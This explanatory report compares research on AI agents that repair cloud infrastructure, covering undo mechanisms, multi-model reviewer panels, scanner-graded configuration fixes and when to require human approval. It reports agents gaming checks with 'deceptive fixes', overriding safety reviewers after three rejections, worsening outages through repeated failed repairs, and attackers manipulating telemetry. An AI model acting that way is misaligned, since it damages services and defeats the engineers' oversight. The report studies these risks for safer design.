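STRATUS divides the work among four agents. A detection agent looks for failures, and a diagnosis agent looks for their cause. Neither can run commands that change anything. A mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair. If the repair fails, an undo agent reverses it. Ordinary program code decides which agent runs next, so a language model cannot skip a stage.

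The central rule is that a failed attempt must not leave the system worse than it was. Chen and colleagues call this Transactional No-Regression. To apply it, STRATUS needs a number for how bad things are, which it calculates as

severity = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability), *L* is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. A system that is completely down has infinite severity.

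Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the system. The mitigation agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS recalculates the severity. If the severity has risen, the undo agent restores the recorded state; otherwise, the changes may stay. Since no attempt can end with a higher severity than it started with, no series of attempts can raise the severity above that of the original fault.

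The guarantee does not cover what happens during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software version raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues call the values in between "hidden", but they are hidden only from the other agents, and customers would still experience an outage twice as severe as the original one.

STRATUS keeps a stack of the old states of the resources it changes, which the undo agent restores from newest to oldest. This suits Kubernetes, where operators describe the state they want and the software works towards it, so restoring the old description usually restores the resource. STRATUS refuses commands it cannot reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

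### A wrong repair, undone

In one test, STRATUS had to repair a hotel-booking application whose databases would not start. Somebody had redeployed the application without its storage classes, which specify the program Kubernetes should use to create disks. All 117 test requests failed.

On the first attempt, the mitigation agent found that a storage class called "geo-storage" was missing and created it. But the agent configured the class to use a program that creates AWS disks, and this cluster used local disks, so no disk appeared. The agent then checked the new storage class, wrongly concluded that it was correct, and attributed the failure to another component.

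The requests kept failing, so the undo agent deleted the new storage class. Kubernetes does not let anyone change which program an existing storage class uses, so leaving the wrong class in place would have blocked a correct one with the same name. On the second attempt, the mitigation agent checked which program the cluster's existing storage classes used and created all six missing classes correctly. After a five-minute wait, the requests succeeded.

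Under the formal rule, the wrong storage class would probably have stayed, since it did no measurable harm. In practice STRATUS is stricter and undoes every attempt that fails to fix the fault. But a successful attempt can include unnecessary changes. On the second attempt, the agent restarted a working service because it had misread an old error message. Nothing reversed the restart, and on a live system it might have interrupted some bookings.

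### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which run demonstration applications and introduce faults into them. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the share of repair problems solved was as follows:

| System | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
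| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of solved problems from three to nine. Without it, each failed repair left the system in a state that was harder to fix. The extra attempts took time, and STRATUS averaged about 14 minutes per problem, compared with less than four for the benchmark's own agent.

On ITBench, undo did not change the success rate. In eight problems, STRATUS could clear the fault by restarting the affected pods (the small units in which Kubernetes runs programs) because the benchmark's fault did not carry over to the new pod. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults, such as a wrong setting that survives a restart.

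The samples are small, and the 69.2% comes from the best of five settings for the randomness of the model's output. The other four gave between 33.3% and 56.4%. The models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably solve more problems and need to undo their changes less often.

There is little independent evidence from live systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of published research, classes the evidence for STRATUS as benchmark-level. The survey found several operations agents in production use, including one with 7.1% agent-induced errors after more than a year. In every case, the operator that built the agent supplied the figures.

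### When undo is not enough

STRATUS's guarantee depends on three assumptions, and security repairs can break all of them.

Every action the agent takes must have an inverse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when a change affects an application's own data or something outside the system. Undo cannot restore deleted data that has no backup, and it cannot reverse a data leak or recall a sent message.

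A follow-up action can sometimes limit the damage. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) describe agents that detect and clean up after their own mistakes. For example, if an agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, one rule has it delete the copy and check that no others remain. AIR cleaned up more than 95% of the incidents in its tests, which covered coding, computer-use and robot-style agents but not cloud operations.

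An agent may not know whether it has a change to undo. *UndoBench* (2026), which tests recovery separately from skill at the task, includes operations whose reply gets lost. If the agent was switching cloud traffic to a new route, it can check which route is active before trying again. But if it was adding an entry to an audit log it cannot read, the safe choice is to stop rather than risk a duplicate.

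The health measure must also detect the harm. In another STRATUS test, one service was running the wrong program, and 115 of 117 requests failed even though every pod looked healthy. STRATUS detected the problem because it also sends test requests. The benchmarks' checks can be narrower. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is up, and ITBench accepts one if the alert clears.

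If STRATUS closed the open database port, the warehouse contractor's orders would fail, but the failures might never raise an alert in the company's account. Severity would then stay the same and the change would remain. The opposite mistake, opening the port to the whole internet to fix a connection fault, would be worse. The alert would clear, and severity would fall because the formula does not count exposed data.

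Finally, a safe undo requires that nobody else change the system while the agent works. STRATUS uses a lock to stop its own agents from making changes at the same time, but engineers and other vendors' tools can still make them. Restoring the saved state may therefore erase an engineer's newer edit or bring back a setting that is no longer safe, as happened with the old plan in AWS's DNS outage.

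An agent may also undo a good repair because of other activity, such as a traffic surge that can raise severity just after the repair. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring how many harmful changes trigger a rollback and how many harmless ones do. In its made-up example, a system rolls back 18 of 20 harmful changes and 2 of 20 harmless ones.

Most real changes are healthy. If 10 changes in 1,000 were harmful, the same system would correctly reverse nine of them and wrongly reverse 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Each wrong reversal of a security repair would bring back the vulnerability.

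### AOI separates diagnosis from changes

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticises STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution. The paper reports that STRATUS sometimes attempted repairs too early and damaged the system's state, which led to further failures.

AOI also has four agents. The Observer works out what may be wrong and chooses the next step, but cannot run commands. The Probe runs read-only commands. The Executor makes changes, using only commands that match one of 47 approved patterns, and can ask for a final check before acting. The Compressor summarises the results for the Observer, which never receives the raw output.

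The criticism is only partly fair. STRATUS's diagnosis agent cannot make changes either, although its mitigation agent both plans repairs and carries them out. AOI does not completely separate planning from execution, because its Executor writes the repair commands it runs. When a command fails, the Executor analyses the error and writes a corrected one.

When both used the small model GPT-4o-mini, AOI solved 58.1% of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks and STRATUS solved 43.0%. Most of these tasks involve only finding or explaining a fault. On the 13 repair tasks, AOI solved 53.8% and STRATUS solved 23.1%.

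The paper's headline result of 66.3% is less useful. It comes from another model, Qwen3-14B, and counts a task as solved if any of five separate runs succeeded. The average run solved 38.6% of all tasks and 23.1% of repairs. Each benchmark run starts afresh, but on a live system failed runs would leave their changes behind.

The choice of model may matter more than how the work is divided. A simple agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.9% of the repair tasks, more than AOI or STRATUS did in any of these tests, but only 15.4% of the tasks that asked for a fault's root cause. Yang and colleagues suggest that it recognises common remedies, such as restarting a pod, without working out the cause. This is a concern for automatic undo, because a remedy that hides the symptom will pass the health check.

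With a trained Observer, the average success rate on 63 tasks not used in training rose from 33.7% to 42.9%, but the success rate for repairs stayed at 14.3%. Both papers measure how many tasks the agents solved, not how much damage they did along the way, so the results are better evidence of the agents' competence than of their safety.

### Several models that must certify a change

A reviewer can also check an agent's changes before the agent makes them. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example much like the open database port, in which an agent investigating a database timeout opens the firewall to the whole internet. The agent has permission to do this, and the request is technically valid. STRATUS might keep such a change, but a reviewer asked to look for security problems should object.

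In He and Yu's system, the agent submits a proposed change with supporting evidence, and a panel of two, four or seven AI reviewers votes on it. Riskier changes get more reviewers. The risk score is the highest of several risks instead of their average, so an irreversible deletion scores high even if it affects very little. The reviewers use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Votes count for more if they come from reviewers that have been reliable, and reviewers in critical roles can veto a change.

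The reviewers cannot change anything themselves. A separate gate applies the change after checking the signed votes. It also rejects an approval if the recorded state of the infrastructure has changed since the vote.

He and Yu tested the system on 500 invented scenarios. On those they had set aside for the final test, the share of unsafe changes approved was as follows:

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved |
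|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% |
| The agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% |
| A panel of different models and roles | 0.3% |

The mixed panel also rejected 3.1% of safe changes. Its median decision time was between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk.

The panel's advantage depends on its members making different mistakes. If four reviewers each missed 18.5% of unsafe changes independently, only 0.185⁴, or about 0.1%, of unsafe changes would get past all four. The copies of a single model came close to always missing the same changes, which would make four reviewers no better than one.

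Different models can still make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text. He and Yu simulated this by varying the correlation between reviewers' errors. The panel approved 0.1% of unsafe changes with no correlation, 0.8% with a correlation of 0.5, and 8.4% with full correlation.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of using different models. The single-model panel used a compact, fast model, while the mixed panel also included two frontier models, so some of the improvement may come from stronger reviewers. Giving every reviewer the same general role also raised unsafe approvals, to 14.8%. He and Yu wrote the scenarios from templates and decided which changes were safe. They did not test human reviewers, so the results do not show whether the panel is safer than an engineer.

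Even very different models can make the same mistake if they receive the same incomplete information. The reviewers have no network access and rely on the agent's evidence and a snapshot of the system. If the contractor appears in neither, all seven could reasonably approve closing the port.

### When the evidence is wrong

A tool can run without error and still return a false result. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns et al., 2026) gives the example of a tool that checks whether a server is reachable at a stored address. If the network has since reassigned that address to another machine, the tool contacts the wrong machine and reports that the server is healthy.

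RIVA looks for drift and other faults but does not repair them. One of its two agents decides what to check, and the other works out how. They reach a conclusion only after checking the same thing with two different tools, on the theory that the tools are unlikely to both be wrong. For example, if the usual command for reading a program's logs returns nothing, an agent with direct access to the machine could open the log file instead.

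Abuzakuk and colleagues tested this on AIOpsLab by making one tool return empty text. RIVA solved 50.0% of the tasks and an ordinary agent solved 27.3%. With every tool working, RIVA solved 43.8% and the ordinary agent 28.0%. The faulty tools barely affected the ordinary agent, and RIVA did slightly better with them, so these averages are a poor measure of resistance to false evidence. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of RIVA's advantage with working tools to dividing the work between two agents.

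The faulty tools did more harm when the agents had to locate a fault. With the log tool broken, both success rates halved, from 22.2% to 11.1% for the ordinary agent and from 40.0% to 20.0% for RIVA.

Requiring more checks is not always possible. RIVA solved no tasks when it needed three different tools to agree, because the benchmark did not offer enough ways to check the same thing. This is a failure for an agent that only investigates, but stopping to ask a person would often be the right response for an agent that is about to change a live system and cannot complete its checks.

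Two checks also help less if they share a source. If a database holds a wrong value, two monitoring tools that read from it will both report that value. An agent has less reason to suspect a plausible but false number than an empty log.

Security researchers have shown that attackers can lead operations agents to make wrong repairs by manipulating telemetry, the logs and measurements a system produces about itself. He and Yu list such tampering as a threat to their system but do not report testing the system against it. Their signatures can show that nobody altered the evidence after the agent collected it, but not that the evidence was true when the agent collected it.

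Automatic undo has the same weakness, because STRATUS uses telemetry to decide whether a repair worked. If the telemetry wrongly shows a healthy system, a harmful change stays in place. A safer check, such as a test order from the contractor's network, would not depend on the evidence that led to the repair.

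## How often AI-written configuration fixes are right

In a recommendation-only design, a bad fix does no harm until someone applies it. Safety then depends on how many proposed fixes are bad and how many of those a reviewer catches. Reviewers miss many, as Anthropic found in its experiment with planted commands, so the quality of the fixes matters.

Evidence on how often AI-written configuration fixes are right is limited. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026), a review of research on language models in software security, found little work on the security of infrastructure code and called for tests on production workloads. Most measurements so far come from test files and test machines.

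### What IaC-Guard-V tested

In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) gave three models 70 faulty configuration files to repair, 50 written for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes. The files came from the test suite of Checkov, an open-source scanner for infrastructure code, and each broke a different Checkov rule. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models would probably do better.

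Each model was tested on every file in three ways. The first was a plain prompt to fix the security problem, with no description of the problem. The second was a detailed prompt that named the rule, the resource and the lines, and required an answer in a fixed format. The third began with the detailed prompt and, if the repair failed, gave the model the scanner's output and up to two more attempts.

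A repair succeeded if Checkov could read the file, the original finding was gone, and no new rule had failed. Chauhan also measured how much of the file each model changed, but a large rewrite did not count against it. The results for the Terraform files were as follows:

| Model | Method | Finding removed | New finding introduced | Passed all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Plain | 46% | 0% | 46% |
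| Opus 4.6 | Detailed | 34% | 4% | 34% |
| Opus 4.6 | With retries | 92% | 2% | 92% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 44% | 0% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Detailed | 34% | 10% | 32% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | With retries | 76% | 8% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Plain | 52% | 12% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Detailed | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | With retries | 74% | 6% | 70% |

The Kubernetes files were easier to repair. Both Claude models fixed all 20 with every method, while Llama fixed 45% with the plain prompt and all of them with retries.

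The low Terraform scores for single attempts partly reflect the test. The plain prompt didn't specify which fault Checkov would look for, so the model had to guess. With the detailed prompt, Chauhan suggests, the model focused on the named resource and missed others in the same file that broke the same rule. Checkov still reported the rule as failed, even if the named resource was now correct. The first retry gave the model that information, and Opus, which had repaired 17 files on its first attempt, repaired 28 more on its second.

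The 92% is probably too high, because Checkov, the scanner that gave the model feedback, also graded the result. The figure measures how often Opus can satisfy Checkov within three attempts. The check for new problems is also lenient because it compares lists of failed rules for the whole file. If one storage bucket already failed a rule, a repair that made a second bucket fail the same rule would still pass.

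### A repair that passes the scan and breaks the service

One of the Terraform files describes a launch configuration, a template AWS uses to start new servers when a service needs more capacity. The template gives each server a public internet address and leaves its disk unencrypted. Checkov flagged the unencrypted disk, but Sonnet removed the public address instead. The finding remained, so the repair failed the check. Sonnet added the encryption on its second attempt.

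The scanner caught this mistake only because the model had left the disk unchanged. If the model had made both changes, the repair would have passed, because Checkov could have read the file, the disk finding would have been gone, and removing a public address should not break a security rule. But if customers connect to these servers directly, they could not have reached any new ones. Existing servers would have kept their addresses, so the service would have worked until demand rose and it tried to add servers.

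Deleting the warehouse contractor's rule would also pass Checkov's scan, which, like the re-check after an automatic AWS repair, has no information about who connects to the servers. If the file contained several resources, a repair that deleted the faulty server might pass too.

Chauhan did not test whether the repaired services would work, and left for future research whether repairs preserve the owner's intent. The rates of new findings in the table therefore exclude this kind of damage, and the study provides no way to estimate how often it would occur.

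### Plans and rewrites

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) also checked whether Terraform could produce a plan, its list of the changes it would make. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. Gemini removed the finding in 83% of 96 repairs, but Terraform could produce a plan for only 40%. Many of the failures came from missing dependencies in the test environment, so 40% understates the quality of the repairs.

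Alsaid and colleagues also report "deceptive fixes", which satisfy the scanner but leave the risk in place. They classified 10 of 14 Gemini repairs to real-world code as deceptive. This evidence is weak because nine of the ten concerned a single rule, and the researchers found no deceptive fixes among 31 repairs after supplying missing dependencies. A more useful result for reviewers is that 10 of the 23 Gemini repairs they judged correct introduced at least one new finding, so even a correct repair can need a second look.

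Retries can also make code fail security checks it had passed. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) followed 5,968 sequences in which Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote Terraform code and then revised it up to five times. In 3.3% of the sequences, a revision made a previously passing check fail outright. The figure is 13.8% when including cases where the check may have failed for only some of the resources it covered. Revisions that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other revisions. This link between large rewrites and broken checks is more likely to hold for newer models than the failure rates, which come from 2024 models.

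### Trying the repair in a copy first

A trial run can reveal some damage that a scanner cannot. The survey by Shahriar and colleagues describes a two-phase method for repairing cloud security settings, in which an agent tries the repair in a sandboxed copy and then applies the verified steps to production. The method comes from *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which proposes it for cloud management in general and does not test it.

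In the first phase, the agent experiments freely in a test account. To update a company's network gateways, for example, it creates a new gateway there and tries different ways of updating it. It then writes the steps that worked as a small program, which other software can test or check against company policy. In the second phase, the agent runs the program in production and adapts it to current conditions, such as a surge in load. This adaptation is a weak point because the agent has not tried the steps it changes.

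The paper's only results come from a pilot without a sandbox, in which agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o did simple jobs on Azure virtual machines. On three tasks that changed existing machines, the closest thing to a repair, three agents had a success rate of 67% and the one that used Terraform had 33%. One task was to save a machine's image, destroy the machine and create a new one from the image. The agents that had to do this step by step failed to save the image. The models are too old and the tasks too few to show what agents can do now.

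Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) later tested a tool for a related job, updating Terraform code after the live account has drifted from it. At least one of the tool's three tries succeeded in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for the baseline. Such a tool would help after an urgent live repair, but the study did not test the sandbox method.

Suppose the company with the open database port copies the database and its firewall into a test account. The agent deletes the firewall rule there, runs the company's tests and finds nothing wrong. No orders fail, because the contractor's stock system connects to the real database, not the copy. The agent then deletes the rule in production, and the orders stop. Replaying recorded traffic against the copy might have revealed the problem, but only if the contractor had connected during the recording.

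*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes a sandbox that also measures how an action affects downstream services before allowing the action in production. This should help with a company's own services but not with the contractor's, which the company cannot copy.

A copy also leaves out the changes others are making to the real system. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, give the example of one agent that plans to delete a virtual machine while another plans to replace it. Each plan would work in a sandbox. In production, the first agent may keep retrying a failed deletion until it destroys the replacement. Production also has shared limits, such as the number of processors a customer may use in a region, and a test account with its own allowance would not show that the production account had reached its limit. Li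 and colleagues are building a system that checks each change against the current shared state just before sending it to the cloud provider.

### SHIELDS and operating-system settings

*SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) lets agents apply their fixes to running test machines. It repairs Linux settings, such as file permissions, that violate a US Department of Defense security standard. A triage agent sets aside findings that are too risky to automate. Hard-coded rules always exclude changes to disk partitions and file systems, which could leave a machine unable to start. A repair agent proposes a fix, and two other agents review it, one for quality and one for the safety of the whole system. If both approve, the repair agent applies the fix and a scanner checks the setting again. Each finding gets up to three attempts.

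The safety review can delay a dangerous change but not prevent it, because the repair agent's published instructions are to go ahead with its best plan after three rejections in a row.

Hamara and colleagues tested six models, most of them open-weight, on three machines. On the largest machine, the results were:

| Model | Findings fixed, of 150 |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 110 (73%) |
| Mercury 2 | 108 (72%) |
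| gpt-oss-20b | 89 (59%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48 (32%) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 39 (26%) |
| Trinity Large | 37 (25%) |

None of these models was among the strongest available, so the table shows what a company might get from models it can mostly run itself. Trinity Large did worst despite having the most parameters. Hamara and colleagues suspect that skill at using tools to gather information matters more than size.

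The best result came from the large machine. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, fixed 32 of 60 findings on the medium machine and 4 of 13 on the small one, perhaps because the large machine had more easy findings. The paper's results also count only 150 of the roughly 250 findings reported for the large machine at the start. If the triage step set aside the other 100, the system fixed about 44% of the total.

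Hamara and colleagues instruct their safety agent to check that critical services such as remote login still work, but they give no count of breakages. They leave to future work a formal rollback system and reviewers that consider what software the machine is meant to run. Their 73%, like Chauhan's 92%, is a scan pass rate.

Scanning, fixing and scanning again would work for cloud settings too, but the safety checks would carry over less well. An agent on a Linux machine can see whether that machine's services are running, whereas a cloud firewall rule may serve another company's system. The researchers also started every run from a clean snapshot of the machine, and no single snapshot can restore all of a cloud account's roles, routes and firewalls. The rule against blocking the repair agent's own remote login does have a direct equivalent, which is that a cloud agent should not remove the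 permissions that it or an engineer would need to reverse its change.

### What this means for the approver

If a tool rescans its fixes and discards the failures, every fix the approver sees has passed, so the approver cannot use the scan result to tell good fixes from bad ones. None of these papers measured how many passing fixes would break a service. Opus's 50 plain-prompt repairs produced no new findings, but the true rate of new findings could still be about 6%, estimated by dividing three by the number of trials.

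The Terraform plan is more informative. For the launch configuration, it would have listed the change of address next to the encryption. The plan matters even for fixes that look routine. Missing encryption was the easiest fault in Chauhan's test, and with retries the three models together repaired 97% of such cases. But on AWS, a database's encryption setting normally can't be changed after the database is created, so Terraform may carry out a one-line edit by deleting the existing database and creating an empty one. Checkov would pass the edit, but the plan would show that Terraform is going to replace the database. If Terraform cannot produce a plan, the approver should send the fix back.

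Approvers should also send back fixes that rewrite unrelated parts of a file. With the plain prompt, Llama's median repair changed about half as many lines as the original file contained, and an unwanted edit is easy to miss in a rewrite that size. Asking again is cheap, since in Chauhan's test a successful repair by Opus with retries cost about five cents, and a run took 15 seconds on average.

For changes to networks and access, the approver needs evidence from outside the file and the plan, such as connection logs from the past month or an answer from the team that owns the service. Models also get these changes wrong more often. With retries, the three models in Chauhan's test repaired 67% of the network faults.

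## When waiting costs more than a bad fix

An exposure stays open while an approver sends a fix back or checks with another team to find out who uses a service, so reviewing every change is not necessarily the safe choice. In August 2026, two engineers who write about running online services disagreed publicly over how much agents should do before a person gets involved.

### Who should answer the alarm

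Companies that run online services usually keep an engineer on call to answer alarms at any hour. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that this system exists to ration human attention. Waking an engineer uses up that attention, so companies set their alarms not to go off for small warning signs. Agents could run thousands of cheap checks and investigate every result. They would close false alarms, repair what they could, and call an engineer only when stuck, with the evidence already collected.

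Tane still gives people a large role. Some repairs would run automatically, but an investigation should normally end in a pull request that explains the cause and the fix, which an engineer accepts or rejects. Tane, who is building a company on this idea, suggests starting with a two-week trial in which the agent gets read access and investigates the team's noisiest alert, while engineers count how often they find something it missed. This is an easy and safe way to test diagnosis, but a noisy alert is mostly false alarms, so the agent could do well without facing a serious fault.

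Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, on the Surfing Complexity blog. Hochstein regards an agent on call as a control system, like an autopilot. A controller has to be complex enough to handle every state the system can get into, and agents are complex enough to handle many. But that complexity also makes the whole system harder for people to understand when the agent fails. Hochstein points to the crashes of Air France 447 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft as cases where automated controls behaved unexpectedly.

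Hochstein expects agents to repair many incidents successfully. He worries that when an incident is too hard for them, they will keep attempting repairs and make the outage worse. Engineers would then join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), also warns that an agent can build further actions on its first mistake.

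Parts of Hochstein's prediction have already happened. In AWS's October outage, an automatic failover kept removing working capacity until engineers turned it off. In the STRATUS tests, failed repairs left the system harder to fix when the agent could not undo them.

The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent can tell when it is stuck. Tane's design relies on this ability because the agent decides when to call a person.

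### Where Claude helps Anthropic's engineers

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Anthropic's Claude models online, calls Claude "superhuman" at gathering information. On New Year's Eve 2025, Palcuie asked it to investigate a rise in server errors. Claude traced the errors to requests with exactly 22 images and found that about 200 accounts had all begun sending such requests at the same time. It then found about 4,000 accounts, most still unused, that had been created in the same period from one email template. Claude concluded that this was fraud, while Palcuie would have reported the errors as an ordinary bug.

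Claude is much less reliable at working out causes. Anthropic's servers cache their work on each conversation so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. If they lose the cache, they must redo that work, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude concludes every time that demand has risen and Anthropic needs more servers, but the lost cache caused both the extra requests and the errors. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. With the lesson added to its standing instructions, Claude diagnoses this fault correctly but still confuses correlation with cause in other situations.

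In these cases, Claude did not recognise that it was stuck. It had an explanation that fitted the graph, so under Tane's design it might have added servers without calling anyone. Requiring approval might not have helped either, since Palcuie says a new colleague would believe the explanation. Palcuie works for the company that sells Claude, which makes this criticism more credible. Palcuie gave the talk in March 2026, and newer models may make the mistake less often.

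Another team at Anthropic uses Claude as the first responder to failures in the system that builds and tests the company's code. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Its most common repair is a pull request that the engineer on call reviews. Anthropic does not report how often the first analysis is right, and a mistake in this system mainly delays the company's engineers.

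Google has gone further with AI Operator, an agent that Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe in *AI in SRE*. It repairs minor incidents without approval but needs a person's agreement for critical operations. A separate control system simulates each change before it runs and asks for approval if conditions look unusually risky. If a repair doesn't clear the alert, AI Operator investigates again and tries something else, which is how Hochstein's bad incident would begin. Google's engineers therefore have a "Red Button" that pauses all agents' changes at once. AI Operator has worked on thousands of incidents, but *AI in SRE* does not give its error rate.

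Other companies now sell similar agents. The vendor NeuBird claims that its agent can build and roll out a security patch within seconds, subject to the customer's approvals (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*). No person can review a patch that quickly, so the customer would have to approve that kind of patch in advance.

### A simple model

A rough calculation can show when waiting for approval is worth it. It needs seven quantities:

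- *a*, the chance per hour that someone exploits the exposure
- *T*, the number of hours the fix waits for review
- *L*, the loss if someone does exploit it
- *p*, the chance that the proposed fix is bad
- *D*, the damage a bad fix does
- *q*, the chance that the reviewer catches a bad fix
- *c*, the cost of the review

If the tool acts at once, the average cost is *pD*, the chance of a bad fix times its damage. If the fix waits, the average cost has three parts: the risk of a breach in the meantime, the review itself, and the bad fixes that the reviewer misses. Together these come to

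*aTL* + *c* + (1 − *q*)*pD*

Acting at once is cheaper when *pD* is less than this sum. Subtracting (1 − *q*)*pD* from both sides leaves

*aTL* + *c* > *qpD*

The left side is what waiting costs, and the right side is the damage that review prevents.

The model approximates the chance of a breach during the wait as *aT*, which is accurate only when *aT* is small. The exact chance is 1 − (1 − *a*)*ᵀ*. If a key is published on GitHub, an attacker may use it within minutes, so the approximation fails. The chance of a breach is then close to 1, the expected loss from waiting is nearly *L*, and acting at once is better unless the fix could do enormous damage.

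### A public bucket and an unused permission

Suppose a scanner reports two problems at the company with the open database port. One is a storage bucket of customer files that anyone can read. Closing it would be a mistake if the company's website also loads its pictures from there. The other is a permission that a role has not used for months. Removing it would be a mistake if the year-end billing run needs it.

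All the figures below are invented except the 145-hour wait, which is the average repair time for cloud alerts reported earlier. In both cases, a breach costs $500,000, the reviewer catches 70% of bad fixes, and a review costs $100.

| | Public bucket | Unused permission |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly chance of exploitation (*a*) | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Chance the fix is bad (*p*) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Damage from a bad fix (*D*) | $50,000 | $200,000 |
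| Cost of waiting (*aTL* + *c*) | $72,600 | $825 |
| Damage review prevents (*qpD*) | $700 | $7,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Act at once | Wait for review |

The company should close the bucket immediately and have someone review the removal of the permission. The chance of exploitation, *a*, is the hardest number to estimate, but for the bucket it could be 120 times lower and acting at once would still be cheaper. For the permission, a chance about ten times higher would make immediate removal cheaper than review. The chance could rise that much if attackers get faster, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, reports that they already use AI to develop attacks faster and launch them at scale.

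Waiting is expensive for the bucket almost entirely because of the queue, since reading the request might take ten minutes. If a reviewer could answer within 1.2 hours, review would be cheaper for the bucket too. For the permission, review stays cheaper for waits of up to 1,380 hours, or about eight weeks. The example is therefore an argument against leaving urgent findings in a six-day queue, which a company could avoid by automating the fix or by reviewing those findings faster. But fast review at night means waking someone, and if that costs more than $700, acting at once is cheaper however quickly they answer.

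AI can also shorten the wait without making changes itself. In a controlled comparison at Google, engineers who received an AI-written hypothesis about the cause resolved incidents 10% faster on average. Cutting the bucket's wait by 10% would save about $7,250, but waiting would still cost far more than acting.

### What undo, staging and better review change

A reliable way to undo changes reduces *D*. Suppose the company can restore the permission quickly enough to limit the damage to $10,000. If it always did, review would prevent only $350 of damage on average, and removing the permission at once would be cheaper. With these numbers, immediate removal is cheaper only if the company notices the mistake in time for at least about 93% of bad removals. That is unlikely if the permission is needed only at the end of the year, because a health check an hour after the change would pass.

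Undoing a bad change may also become harder as AI speeds up software development. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that returning to the last good version may remove bug fixes and security patches if dozens of other changes have followed the faulty one. They recommend switching off only the faulty feature or having an AI write a targeted correction.

A staged rollout also limits the damage, but it leaves most of the exposure open for longer. If the role exists in many accounts, the company could remove the permission from 5% of them and wait a day before continuing. The extra day would add at most $120 in breach risk. If that day revealed nine in ten bad removals, at 5% of the full damage each, the average costs would be:

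| How the company removes the permission | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Everywhere at once, without review | $10,000 |
| Everywhere at once, after review | $3,825 |
| In stages, without review | $1,570 |
| In stages, after review | $1,380 |

Staging would save more than review here, and adding review would save only another $190. But the nine-in-ten figure is optimistic for a permission that only the year-end run uses. Staging is also a poor fit for the bucket, because a single bucket can't be closed to 5% of the internet as a test, and each extra day of exposure would cost about $12,000.

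Better reviewers would save much more on removing the permission than on closing the bucket. If they caught 95% of bad removals, the average cost of removing the permission everywhere after review would fall from $3,825 to $1,325. Even a perfect reviewer could prevent only $1,000 of damage from closing the bucket. For the permission, even poor reviewers may be worth paying for. If they caught only 13.6% of bad fixes, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, they would prevent $1,360 of damage for $825.

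A company can't assume that *q* will stay the same as it hands more work to agents. Palcuie worries that engineers will lose their skills if they approve repairs instead of finding them, and that junior staff will never learn by handling easy incidents. Both groups would then be least prepared for the incidents that the agent can't solve.

For the bucket, the company can also act first and review afterwards. The tool closes the bucket, saves the old setting and immediately notifies the owner, who can reopen it. If closing the bucket was a mistake, the website would lose its pictures until the owner responded, but the customer files would be safe in the meantime.

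### When D could end the business

The model compares averages, which makes sense for a company that can absorb an occasional loss and benefit from many small savings. It fails if one bad fix could put the company out of business.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one automatic fix in 10,000 deletes the main database and every backup, destroying a business worth $20 million. The average cost is $2,000 per fix, so if acting at once saves $3,000 per fix, it is the better choice under the model. But a company that makes 1,000 such fixes a year has a 9.5% chance of being destroyed within one year and a 63% chance within ten, and if it is destroyed, it gets no savings from later fixes.

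Testing would probably not reveal the danger in time, because the company would need about 30,000 fixes without a disaster to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 causes one. An agent that misinterprets one setting may also repeat the mistake in every account before anyone notices.

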